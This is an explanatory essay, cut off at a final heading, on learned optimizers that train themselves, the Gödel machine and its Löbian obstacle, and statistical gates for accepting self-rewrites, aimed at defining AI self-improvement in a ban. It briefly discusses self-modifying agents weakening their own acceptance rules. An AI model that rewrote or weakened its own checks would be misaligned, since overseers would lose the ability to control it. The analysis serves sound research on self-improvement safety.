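# Learned optimizers that train themselves, and what they show about defining AI self-improvement in a ban

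## What a learned optimizer is, and what it means for one to train itself

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. A formula sets the size and direction of each adjustment, and people have nearly always written that formula by hand. A learned optimizer is a small neural network that replaces the formula, and it must itself be trained. Starting in 2020, researchers at Google used learned optimizers for that training too. The optimizers first trained their successors and later trained themselves.

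These systems are modest, but they should interest anyone who has to write a rule against AI that improves itself. Drafts of such rules exist, and they have to define what they forbid. "Self-improvement" usually refers to something hazy, such as a laboratory where hundreds of people use current models to help build the next ones. A learned optimizer that trains itself is literally improving itself, and it is small enough to write down in full. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) even claims the dynamic that a ban would target, a "positive feedback loop" in which an optimizer gets faster at making itself better. A definition of self-improvement that excludes this case is hard to interpret. Drafters who include it should know what else their definition covers, because ordinary training uses most of the same machinery.

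### Training with a hand-written rule

The behaviour of a network that classifies handwritten digits depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers it uses to combine its inputs. Networks have anywhere from thousands of weights, in small ones, to billions, in large language models. A loss function turns the network's errors on a batch of examples into one number, where lower is better. The gradient, computed with calculus, gives how steeply the loss would rise if each weight alone increased slightly. An update rule is the formula that uses the gradient, and sometimes other signals from training, to change the weights.

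The simplest one is gradient descent:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The number η (eta) is the step size, or learning rate, and a person normally picks it. Training is very slow if η is too small. *Gradient descent revisited via an adaptive online learning rate* (2018) explains that if η is too large, the loss jumps around and eventually diverges.

Training at scale often uses something a bit more elaborate. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a rule that keeps two running averages for every weight w: one, m, of the gradient g, and another, v, of the gradient's square. With their default settings each step goes

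m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

w ← w − 0.001 × m̂ / (√v̂ + 0.00000001)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. Dividing one average by the square root of the other cancels the gradient's scale, so multiplying every gradient by a hundred leaves the step practically unchanged, and a weight rarely moves by much more than 0.001 at a time. When recent gradients point in opposite directions, m shrinks while v does not, so the step gets smaller. People designed the whole rule and chose its four constants.

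### Replacing the formula with a network

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, started the current line of work. (They trace the general idea to papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber from 1987 and Yoshua Bengio from 1990.) Deep learning had succeeded by learning things that engineers used to design, they argued, and yet engineers still designed the optimizers. Their rule reads

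new weight = old weight + g(gradient, φ)

where g is now a small recurrent network, meaning one that carries a memory from step to step, and φ stands for its own weights. The network had two layers of 20 units. It looked at one weight of the target network at a time, taking in that weight's gradient and putting out that weight's change. Every weight of the target got its own copy of the optimizer, and the copies shared φ but kept separate memories. That is how so small a network can train a much bigger one.

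Finding a good φ requires a second training loop around the usual one. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest definitions of the terms. Inner training applies the optimizer to a task for a number of steps, as one would apply Adam. Outer training, also called meta-training, adjusts φ so that inner training goes better, using an update rule called the outer-optimizer. Outer training takes a lot of compute because each update requires many steps of inner training to measure how good the current φ is.

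Outer training also needs a gradient, or a substitute for one. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored an optimizer by adding up the target network's loss during training, and traced the effect of φ on that sum back through 20 inner steps at a time. Tracing much further back is risky because the outer gradient can grow exponentially with the number of inner steps, as Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2019). For their 2020 optimizer, the same group avoided this problem by trying small random changes to φ and moving towards the ones that scored well.

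The 2016 optimizer learned to train a digit-reading network with 20 hidden units. On that task, it beat Adam and the other hand-written rules by a clear margin, even though their step sizes had been tuned. It kept its lead when the network had 40 units or two layers, or when training ran for 200 steps instead of 100. But the advantage did not carry over when the network's sigmoid units were replaced with ReLU units, which are very common and respond to their inputs differently.

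Learned optimizers have been brittle in this way ever since. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) gives this brittleness and the compute needed for outer training as main reasons for their limited practical use. This may be changing. The optimizer in *Celo2* needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of outer training and stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports a learned optimizer that beats well-tuned AdamW (a variant of Adam) and is competitive with Muon (a newer hand-written rule).

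In the 2016 set-up, Adam did the outer training, with a step size chosen by random search. The learned optimizer replaced the hand-written formula in the inner loop, but the outer loop still used one. Self-application means using a learned optimizer as the outer-optimizer for itself or its successors.

### An example with one learnable number

The whole arrangement fits into a few lines of arithmetic if the learned optimizer shrinks to a single number, the step size η.

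Suppose the model has one weight, w, and the loss is w²/2. The gradient is then w, and the best weight is 0. Inner training starts at w = 1 and takes one step of gradient descent with learning rate η. The gradient at the start is 1, so the step changes w to 1 − η. If η begins at 0.1, the first round of inner training takes w from 1 to 0.9, which is still far from 0.

Outer training scores η by the loss after the inner step, (1 − η)²/2. The gradient of that loss with respect to η is −(1 − η), which is negative for any η below 1. Outer training therefore raises η until it reaches 1, where a single inner step takes w exactly to 0.

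How fast η reaches 1 depends on the outer-optimizer. If it is gradient descent with a fixed step of 0.1, each outer update raises η by 0.1 × (1 − η), so the gap 1 − η shrinks by a tenth. If η is instead used as its own outer step, each update raises η by η × (1 − η). This squares the gap, because (1 − η) − η(1 − η) = (1 − η)².

| Outer updates | Gap with a fixed outer step of 0.1 | Gap with η as its own outer step |
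|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.034 |

Both versions use 0.1 for the first step, so both close 10% of the gap. After that, the fixed version keeps closing 10% of the remaining gap at each step, while the self-applied version closes 19%, then 34%, 57% and 81%. This is a small example of recursive self-improvement, in the sense that each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one.

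Both versions also stop improving at η = 1, because no other step size works better on this task. Self-application changed how quickly the optimizer reached the best value but didn't change what that value was.

The self-applied version is not faster from every starting point, because a poor optimizer can also be poor at repairing itself. If η starts at 0.001, the self-applied version trails the fixed one for ten updates before it pulls ahead, because a tiny step size makes tiny corrections to itself. If η starts above 2, it never recovers. The gap is then below −1, so squaring it gives a number above 1, η turns negative, and every further update widens the gap. The fixed outer step of 0.1 would have brought η back from the same start.

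*Gradient Descent* (Chandra, Meijer and colleagues, 2019) tests a closely related method on a small but real network that recognizes digits. Gradient descent with a poor step size of 0.01 reached 77.5% accuracy after one pass through the data. When a second layer of gradient descent adjusted the step size during training, accuracy rose to 88.4%. A fresh run that started from 0.145, the step size the system had found, reached 88.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting a bad initial choice, and a person who had guessed 0.145 would have got it without the second layer.

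They also stacked optimizers on top of optimizers. Each extra level made the result about ten times less sensitive to a top step size that was too small, until the benefit ran out at five or six levels. Stacks that started with a step size above 100 all did badly. In these stacks, unlike in the setup where η loops back on itself, each level has its own step size, and the top one stays at the value a person chose.

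### Four things that go by one name

People use "self-improvement" for at least four different things, and the example has room for all of them.

In the ordinary case, a model learns by changing its weights under a fixed rule. For example, the weight w goes from 1 to 0.9 while the learning rate η stays the same. Nearly all machine learning works this way. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), puts early programs such as Samuel's 1959 checkers player in this category, because they got better at their task while their learning algorithms stayed the same.

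Once the fixed outer step has brought η to 1, somebody can freeze the trained optimizer and distribute it as a finished tool. This optimizer did not improve itself, because the outer step changed η.

An optimizer can also train its successor. If an optimizer with η frozen at 1 is used as the outer step for a new optimizer whose η starts at 0.1, the new η reaches 1 in a single update. No training could be faster, but the successor is only as good as its parent. A reader told that a system "trained its own successor" therefore still needs to know whether the training was faster, whether the successor was better, or whether the training was merely completed.

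Finally, a system can change how it changes itself. The example does this only when η is also the outer step size, so that each update to η changes the size of the next one. The extreme theoretical case is the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.

Even careful writers mix these meanings. In the historical chapter of their survey, Ren and colleagues say that true self-improvement requires a system to inspect and rewrite its own operating logic, heuristics or learning algorithms. Their formal definition is much wider and covers any agent built on a large model that makes lasting changes to its own weights, or to the software around them, based on signals from its own operation. If a language model writes practice problems and answers them, and an ordinary optimizer then trains it on the answers, it clearly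 meets the formal definition but probably not the historical one. A ban that used one of these definitions could therefore cover quite different systems from a ban that used the other.

### The fixed layer

Even with η as its own outer step, most of the example never changes. A person chose the loss w²/2, the start at w = 1, the limit of one inner step, the scoring of η by the loss it leaves, and the form of the rule, which can only subtract a multiple of the gradient. These make up the fixed layer, the parts of a self-improving system that people set and the system cannot change. In the example, the fixed layer puts the ceiling at η = 1.

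Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that automating the search for a learning algorithm usually moves the human engineering up a level, because someone then has to design the search algorithm. They tried to remove that level too, with a network that makes all of its own changes, but they still needed a rule that gives better-performing versions more running time. They leave open whether that rule counts as an optimizer.

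A fixed layer can also be useful. Moudgil and colleagues deliberately left the step size for the user to tune rather than letting their learned optimizer control it. They say this separation helped the optimizer, which was trained on tiny images, work on far larger tasks.

To judge whether a system improves itself, we need to know which parts it cannot change and how much of the improvement comes from them. Removing one hand-written part does not settle whether the system improves itself. When Metz and colleagues removed hand-written optimizers at every level in 2021, people still chose the tasks, the scoring, and the competition in which better optimizers replaced worse ones.

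## Mathematical proof: the Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is a design with almost no fixed layer. Even the part of its software that requires a proof before each rewrite can be rewritten. Schmidhuber (2003) set out the design in *Gödel Machines* and revised it until 2006. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

The Gödel machine is, in theory, the clearest case of a system improving itself, and the closest thing the field has to a standard for doing so safely. Later systems use the name without requiring proofs, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a language-model agent that tests its rewrites instead.

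### How the machine works

A Gödel machine is a computer that runs once, for T time steps. Its memory at any moment is a string of bits, s, and its software, p, is part of that string. The software initially consists of a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it and looks for rewrites. The problem solver can be any existing method, even a poor one. Schmidhuber's candidates include his own self-referential network of 1993.

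A utility function defines the machine's goal. Typically it is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ Σ_{τ=time}^{T} r(τ) | s, Env ]

Env is the state of the environment, and r(τ) is the reward that the machine receives at step τ. Σ adds up the rewards from the current step, time, to the last one, T. The environment may react unpredictably, so E_μ averages over its possible reactions, weighted by a probability distribution μ. The designers need not know μ, only a set M of distributions that contains it. The vertical bar means "given". So u is the machine's expected total reward over its remaining lifetime, given its own state and the environment's. Slow computation automatically lowers u, because it uses up steps in which the machine could have received rewards.

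The software also contains axioms, the statements from which every proof starts. They cover how the hardware changes s from one step to the next, what resources actions use, which inputs count as rewards, what the designers know about the environment, the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, the initial contents of s, and u itself. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits both equal 1. Since the initial contents of s include p, the machine carries a complete description of its own program. A program can do this without circularity because it can contain instructions for printing itself.

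The proof searcher writes proofs by running many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique can extend a proof only by fetching an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has just read from its own memory, so it cannot add an invalid step. A technique can also write a candidate program, switchprog, that would rewrite p.

The machine acts when a proof arrives at a target theorem, which has the form

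u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

Here t₁ is a moment in the near future, far enough off to leave time for checking, and s(t₁) and Env(t₁) are the states of the machine and the environment at that moment. The switchbit is one bit of memory that determines whether switchprog takes over (1) or the current software keeps running (0). The sign ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown", so the two sides describe the same machine and environment except for that bit. The inequality holds if switching to switchprog at t₁ brings more expected reward than keeping the current software, which would continue to search for other rewrites.

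Once the machine has such a proof, it confirms that t₁ has not yet passed, sets the switchbit to 1 and, just after t₁, gives control to switchprog. That program can overwrite all of p, along with the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function, but it cannot change parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. According to Schmidhuber, the machine could not give itself a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards, because it would first have to prove that the new function is better according to the old one.

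Some possible rewrites don't look much like improvement. If the best strategy in some environment is to press one lever forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A machine that will run for a hundred years might instead spend the first ten building itself faster hardware. Both changes count as improvements under u, which measures expected reward rather than capability.

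### The optimality theorem

A program that adopts the first improvement it finds will often make a small gain and miss a larger one. Schmidhuber's main theorem rules this out in a particular sense. If the utility function can be written formally, and the axioms and rules are consistent, meaning they never yield a contradiction, then every rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find a different one.

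The proof starts from the case where the switchbit stays at 0. The present software then keeps running and looking for rewrites, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of every better rewrite the searcher would find later, less the time needed to find it. If waiting were the better choice, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

This last step needs more than consistency, because consistent axioms can still be false. For example, if an axiom understates how long an instruction takes on the real hardware, the machine could prove, without any contradiction, that a harmful rewrite is useful. So the guarantee depends on axioms that are true of the actual machine and the world. It also takes u as given, so if the designers wrote down the wrong goal, the machine gets provably better at pursuing that goal.

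The same reasoning covers later rewrites, because u counts reward to the end of the machine's life, so the left-hand side includes the effects of every change the new software later makes. Chandra and colleagues' stacks of optimizers always ended in a step size that a person had set. A Gödel machine has no such top level, because a single proof must cover all the levels at once.

Under the theorem, a rewrite is "globally optimal" only compared with what this particular searcher would find, starting from its axioms, in the time that remains. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never reach.

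### An example: switch now or keep searching

Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns one unit of reward per finished job. A job takes 10 steps, so its current software could finish 100. The machine has found a subroutine that cuts a job to 8 steps and takes 40 steps to install. For simplicity, assume the machine cannot work while it searches and stops searching once it starts work. If it switches now, it can finish (1,000 − 40) / 8 = 120 jobs.

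That beats 100, but the target theorem compares switching now with leaving the switchbit at 0, which lets the search continue. Suppose that after n more steps the machine would find a still better subroutine, which cuts a job to 6 steps and also takes 40 to install. Waiting then yields (960 − n) / 6 jobs. If n is 120, that is 140 jobs, so the machine should wait. The two options tie at 120 jobs when n is 240. Above that, switching now is better, and the 8-step subroutine is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense even though the 6-step one exists. To switch now, the machine has to prove that n is above 240, so it must prove something about how its own proof searcher behaves.

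A rough bound is sometimes enough to justify a rewrite. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine of the proof searcher. Suppose the rewrite takes 40 steps and halves the time needed to find the 6-step subroutine, from n steps to n/2. It then saves time whenever n is above 80. The machine only needs to work out whether it will finish more jobs with the rewrite than without it, not how many.

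### What proof leaves out and what it costs

Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful rewrites will therefore have no proof, and the machine has to skip them. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That reply is fair in mathematics but less convincing in engineering, where people adopted Adam and the learned optimizers because they worked in trials, without first proving that they would. Schmidhuber's earlier self-modifying programs also relied on trials. His success-story algorithm checked whether reward had come in faster since each self-modification, and undid the changes that failed the check. He regards the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, but the earlier programs are the ones that solved tasks.

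Finding proofs also takes a lot of computation. The initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their length. With ten instructions to choose from, a technique of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the search time. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher has the best possible order of complexity, meaning it is slower than the best technique by at most a constant factor, which is around 10²⁰ if that technique has 20 instructions.

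Schmidhuber (2007) recognizes that such guarantees can be worth little in practice. He gives the huge constant overhead of an earlier method by Marcus Hutter as his motive for the Gödel machine. The machine can in principle prove speed-ups of its own searcher and so shrink that overhead, but it has to find the first of those proofs with its unimproved search. Designers could shorten the wait by supplying useful theorems as extra axioms, and Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which ones. In 2012, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked towards an implementation. They laid the groundwork with a programming language in which running code can inspect and change itself, but did not build a machine that proves its own rewrites useful.

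Better theorem provers would speed up the search, but they would not supply the axioms about the world. Schmidhuber sees no obstacle in principle, since scientists routinely write down formal assumptions about uncertain things and the machine can reason with probabilities. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) agree in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, but they think it is difficult in practice to get the required model and proof for a change to a complex learning system.

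Learned optimizers show how hard such a proof would be. Andrychowicz and colleagues found by experiment that their 2016 optimizer lost its advantage on networks with ReLU units. To prove this beforehand, they would have needed axioms about images and networks that imply it.

### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites won't be destructive because the machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, taking into account all its consequences, including later rewrites. But those later rewrites will also rest on proofs, so the machine has to prove that whatever its successor proves useful really is useful. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to such a proof.

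Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derived it for an agent whose architecture is "very similar" to a Gödel machine. Their agent has a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It accepts a suggestion only together with a proof, in some formal theory T, that the expected utility is at least as high as the default's. (Schmidhuber allows a relaxed target theorem of this kind, with ≥ in place of >.)

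Now let the suggestion be to build a successor of the same design, which will check its proofs in a theory T′. In plain words the case for it is easy. The successor will either take its default action or take one that it has proved to be at least as good, so it will do at least as well as the default. To turn this into a formal proof, T must contain the following principle for every statement φ:

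if T′ proves φ, then φ is true.

The natural choice is to let the successor use the same theory, so that T′ = T. When φ is "0 = 1", the principle becomes "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, T does not prove 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. T has therefore proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a theory of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that the default action is the worst one available. If T is consistent, as mathematicians generally take ordinary set theory to be, it cannot prove the principle, so the proof fails and the agent cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

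The sped-up proof searcher in the example has the same gap. The example assumed that the search would find a subroutine that worked, but in general the machine cannot determine in advance what it will find. To prove that finding rewrites sooner is a gain, it has to prove that the rewrites it will accept are gains.

Adding the principle anyway can make an agent put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone eventually presses a button. It can press now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that someone eventually will, so waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot complete the argument, so it presses the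 button. The obstacle that prevents the agent from making good rewrites therefore also blocks this bad reasoning.

One partial way around it is to use a hierarchy of theories in which each can prove the one below it sound. An agent that starts with the seventh theory can justify only seven rewrites. Another is to use an endless sequence of theories in which each proves the next sound, but only for a restricted class of statements, such as "up to step n, the AI does not destroy the world" for every n. This permits unlimited rewrites, and Fallenstein and Soares show how to express a goal of discounted future reward in the restricted form.

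Dropping the requirement of certainty may also help. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had no positive result, but the paper sketches some for agents that maximize expected utility. Using probabilities is not enough by itself, though. Fallenstein and Soares point to an earlier probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and others, that is subject to almost the same form of the procrastination paradox.

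### Rewrites that destroy the ability to learn

A rewrite that provably raises utility can still ruin a learner if the utility function is short-sighted. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, work out when this happens. Their agent changes itself whenever it can prove an immediate gain in utility, as judged on its limited data.

Their simplest example is a learner that sorts numbers into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. It can change its update rule or raise the degree of the polynomial. A higher degree never fits the existing data worse and often fits it better, so a learner whose utility function rewards fit will keep raising the degree. Eventually it can fit any data, including noise, and a good fit no longer indicates that it has learned anything.

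The general result uses a measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues treat all the predictors that an agent could reach by rewriting itself as one family. Some number of examples is enough to get close to the family's best predictor, whatever process generates the data, if and only if the family's VC dimension is finite.

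This doesn't refute Schmidhuber, because his utility function runs to the end of the machine's life and so would count the damage that the immediate one misses. An agent that loses the guarantee may also keep learning well, since large neural networks often do well on new data even where worst-case bounds of this kind give no guarantee. Using a learned optimizer to train itself is also mostly a different kind of change. A new update rule changes how training moves through a family of predictors but not the family itself, although the choice of update rule can also overfit the data.

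Wang and colleagues propose a remedy with two conditions. A rewrite must improve the score on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new family of predictors must stay within a fixed cap on flexibility. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ, which also limits the number of rewrites. If the initial error is 30%, the best achievable under the cap is 10% and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 rewrites. The rule works only if the agent cannot weaken it, and Wang and colleagues say they have not solved the problem of how to ensure that.

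### Statistics in place of proof

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine still requires a rewrite to be justified before it is adopted, but uses a statistical test instead of a proof. It compares a candidate with the current version on fresh examples and adopts the candidate only if there is strong enough evidence that it is better. Each test has some chance of passing a candidate that is no better, and the designer limits the sum of these chances to, say, 5%. The first test might be allowed a 2.5% chance, the second 0.83%, and so on, with ever smaller shares that never add up to more than 5%. If each test is valid given everything that came before it, the chance of accepting even one useless or harmful change, over a run of any length, is at most 5%. The proof is little more than the rule that the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

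Smaller gains need far more evidence. A formula in the paper gives about 2,400 paired comparisons as enough for a 90% chance of accepting a true gain of ten percentage points on the first test, and about 236,000 for a gain of one point. Other tests may need fewer.

The statistical version also gives up much of what made the original interesting. It certifies a higher score on one declared measure, whereas Schmidhuber's target theorem compares the machine's whole future with and without the rewrite. It also restores the fixed layer, since candidates cannot change the evaluator, the access to test data, the test itself or the record of the error budget.

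Wu and colleagues ran small experiments. In one, a program chose settings for a numerical integration routine over 40 rounds. When it kept every change that looked good on eight sample problems, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the statistical gate, no runs did, and the share of problems solved rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program needed roughly nine times as many evaluations. Wu and colleagues also report that a plain 5% test on each change, with no overall budget, did equally well with fewer evaluations.

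In their other main demonstration, an image classifier proposed lower learning rates for its own further training. The gate accepted the first proposal, which raised accuracy by 12 points, and rejected the second, whose apparent gain of 0.4 points disappeared on fresh draws. The one accepted change was of a kind that engineers make routinely.

A gate that strict can stop a system from changing at all. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested several gates on agents that rewrite the prompts, memory and workflow around a language model whose weights stay fixed. They used two models and three sets of reading and programming tasks, with 30 rounds per run. Of two gates modelled on the Statistical Gödel Machine, one accepted no changes and the other accepted three across all runs. The validation sets held only 200 examples, and by Wu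 and colleagues' formula, a change tested on that many must improve the score by about 34 points to pass reliably.

Gao and colleagues' own gate limits the share of bad changes among those it accepts, whereas the stricter gates are designed to avoid accepting any. On average, 2.8% of the changes it accepted were not improvements, compared with 45.6% for a greedy gate that kept anything with a higher validation score. The formal guarantee is much looser, since with the settings they used it allows an expected 30% of accepted changes to lower performance by ten points or more.

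The final scores in the same experiment were surprisingly close. The careful gate ended 24.8 points above the starting agent on average, and the greedy one ended about 23.6 points above, even though nearly half the changes it accepted were useless or harmful. The greedy agents did lose up to 8.5 points along the way, on average, in the worst setting, which would matter a great deal if the loss were in safety rather than in scores on programming tasks. But most of the gain came from the quality of the proposed changes, which no theorem about gates covers.

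The Gödel machine can therefore serve as a standard for safe self-rewriting, but it doesn't show how fast real systems improve. Its theorem concerns the rewrites that the machine makes, so it also holds for a machine that never finds a proof and never changes its original software. Wu and colleagues included the equivalent policy in their integration experiment, where the program that rejected every proposal never made a mistake and finished with 47% of the problems solved.

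## Experiments in which learned optimizers train learned optimizers

Learned optimizers exist as working systems, unlike the Gödel machine, but they lack its guarantee. When one learned optimizer trains another, nothing checks an update before it takes effect, and people find out afterwards whether it helped. A group at Google tried this in three papers, from 2020, 2021 and 2022. Luke Metz, Daniel Freeman and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein worked on all three, so the last paper is partly the group's assessment of its own earlier claims.

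### A finished optimizer trains new ones

The optimizer that Metz and colleagues built in 2020 has two levels. The upper level is a recurrent network with 64 units, with a separate copy for each tensor, or array of weights, in the network being trained. Each layer usually has one or two tensors. Each copy receives summary statistics about its tensor, such as the size of its gradients, and the current loss on training data and on separate validation data. The copies also exchange information.

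The lower level is a much smaller network that handles one weight at a time. Its inputs include the weight, its gradient, running averages over five different time spans and a message from the upper level. Its main output is a pair of numbers, a and b, and the update rule is

new weight = old weight + exp(a) × b

Since exp(a) is always positive, the sign of b sets the direction of the step, and a changes its size. Metz and colleagues had to scale both numbers down because larger steps made training chaotic. Having two levels keeps the amount of computation manageable, because the larger network runs once per tensor and only the small one runs for every weight.

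For outer training they assembled about 6,000 tasks, from two-dimensional test functions to small image classifiers and language models. The outer loss, L(φ), is the average loss on held-out data over the course of inner training, where φ again stands for the optimizer's weights. They estimated its gradient by trying small random changes to φ, a method called evolution strategies. The method draws a random change ε, with a typical size σ of 0.01 per weight. It runs inner training once with φ + ε and once with φ − ε, and estimates the gradient as

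[L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)] / (2σ²) × ε

Suppose φ were a single number and the draw gave ε = 0.01. If the two runs scored 0.51 and 0.49, the estimate would be 0.02 / 0.0002 × 0.01 = 1, so lowering φ should lower the loss. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same data, so the difference in score comes from φ. A single estimate is very noisy when there are many weights, so Metz and colleagues averaged over many pairs of runs, using 1,024 multi-core workers. Each run lasted 240 to 360 inner steps in the first stage of outer training.

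Adam then used these estimates to update φ. People also steered the training by trying a range of step sizes for Adam, inspecting the results by hand when progress levelled off, and picking several candidates for a second stage of training. Training a learned optimizer this way used roughly 60,000 CPU cores for a month, or about 5,000 CPU-years.

To test self-application, Metz and colleagues fixed the weights of the finished optimizer and used it in place of Adam to train new optimizers from random weights. They compared it with Adam at a step size of 0.00003, which they had used to train the finished optimizer, and at 0.001, which worked best over 10,000 outer updates. Over those 10,000 updates, the learned optimizer did about as well as Adam.

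Metz and colleagues had not expected the learned optimizer to generalize so well, because none of the 6,000 tasks resembled training an optimizer. It also needed no tuning, whereas Adam's step size had to be tuned. But it still depended on a hand-written safeguard, which clipped every component of the outer gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1. They had always applied this clipping before passing the gradient to Adam, and without it neither optimizer made any progress. For technical reasons, they also had to give the learned optimizer the training loss in the input meant for the validation loss, which may have hurt its performance.

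The new optimizers got worse when their training continued past 10,000 updates. The parent's own outer training had included only inner runs of up to 10,000 steps, and Metz and colleagues suggest that it needed longer runs.

The 2020 experiment therefore shows that a learned optimizer can replace Adam for a limited stretch of training. It shows much less about the successors, because it compared two ways of training an optimizer and did not compare the successors with their parent. Its 10,000 updates also covered only part of the parent's own training, which had a second stage. The parent trained successors but did not itself change throughout the experiment.

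### The comparison with a compiler that compiles itself

Metz and colleagues liken this result to the first time a compiler is complete enough to compile itself. A compiler is a program that translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates. The first version then needs outside help, for instance from an older compiler for another language. Once it runs, it can translate its own source code without that help. Such a compiler is called self-hosting, and the idea goes back at least to a 1962 memo by Hart and Levin at MIT. In the 2020 experiment, Adam provided the initial help that the learned optimizer needed.

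The comparison with a compiler that compiles itself is useful for showing generality. A compiler is a large and demanding program, so one that compiles itself correctly can probably compile many other programs. Similarly, training a learned optimizer is a hard and unusual task, so an optimizer that manages it for 10,000 updates is probably good at more than the tasks it was trained on.

Self-hosting alone does not improve a compiler. If a compiler translates its own source code correctly, the new copy does exactly what the old one did. It gets better only when somebody edits the source. Suppose a programmer adds an optimization that makes compiled programs run 10% faster. When the old compiler translates the new source, the resulting compiler produces faster programs but still runs at the old speed, because the old compiler made it. Compiling the source again with the new compiler gives a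 compiler that also runs 10% faster. A third round changes nothing unless somebody edits the source again.

The fixed layer, which consists of the tasks, the scoring and the network design, is the nearest thing a learned optimizer has to source code. The match is loose, because source code determines what a correct compiler does, whereas two outer-optimizers can start from the same tasks and arrive at different weights. A learned optimizer could therefore produce a successor that is better or worse than itself without anyone editing the fixed layer. The learned optimizer also began to fail after 10,000 updates, while a correct compiler doesn't begin to fail partway through a long program.

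### Ten random optimizers train one another

The 2020 experiment still used Adam to train the parent optimizer. In 2021, Metz and colleagues removed Adam. They gave random weights to ten optimizers based on the 2020 design and had them train each other.

The experiment used population-based training, which trains several networks at once and regularly copies the better ones. Each optimizer starts with a randomly chosen member of the population as its outer-optimizer. About every three hours of outer training, the program picks two optimizers at random and tests both on 100 tasks. It keeps the weights of the better one, along with the outer-optimizer that was training it. It then has a 50% chance of switching to a different outer-optimizer, chosen at random. It also has a 10% chance of changing the number of inner steps per gradient estimate, choosing from 200, 300, 400 and 800.

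For example, suppose optimizer A, which C trains, beats optimizer B, which D trains. The program replaces B's weights with a copy of A's, and about half the time C also replaces D as the trainer of that copy. C then gains influence because the optimizer it trained did well. Meanwhile, another member of the population is training C, and whenever C improves, A's training improves immediately. This was not possible in the 2020 experiment, where the parent's weights were fixed.

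At the start, none of the ten optimizers can train anything, because a network with random weights turns gradients into more or less arbitrary changes. The earliest progress probably came from the competition, which copies the random optimizers that happen to step slightly downhill. The competition also lets the population recover from failure. In the example with a single step size, a value that started above 2 never recovered, but here a copy of a working optimizer can replace one that has diverged.

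Metz and colleagues measured progress by running each optimizer for 10,000 inner steps on 100 tasks. Early on, the optimizers either diverged or learned slowly. After several days they matched Adam using one fixed step size for every task. Outer training then sped up, and the final optimizers beat Adam even when Adam's step size was tuned separately for each task. This last comparison used tasks from the training distribution, so it doesn't show how well the optimizers would do on other kinds of task.

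The optimizer trained with Adam in 2020 had also beaten Adam with a separately tuned step size on the tasks the optimizer was trained on. Self-application therefore reached a level that training with Adam had already reached, and the 2021 paper contains no evidence that it could go further.

The fixed layer was still large. It included the tasks, the outer loss, the rules of the competition, the method of estimating the outer gradient, the design of the network and the size of the population. The system could change the weights of the ten optimizers, which of them trained which, and one setting with four allowed values, but it could not change what counted as a better optimizer.

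### What a matched run with Adam would have measured

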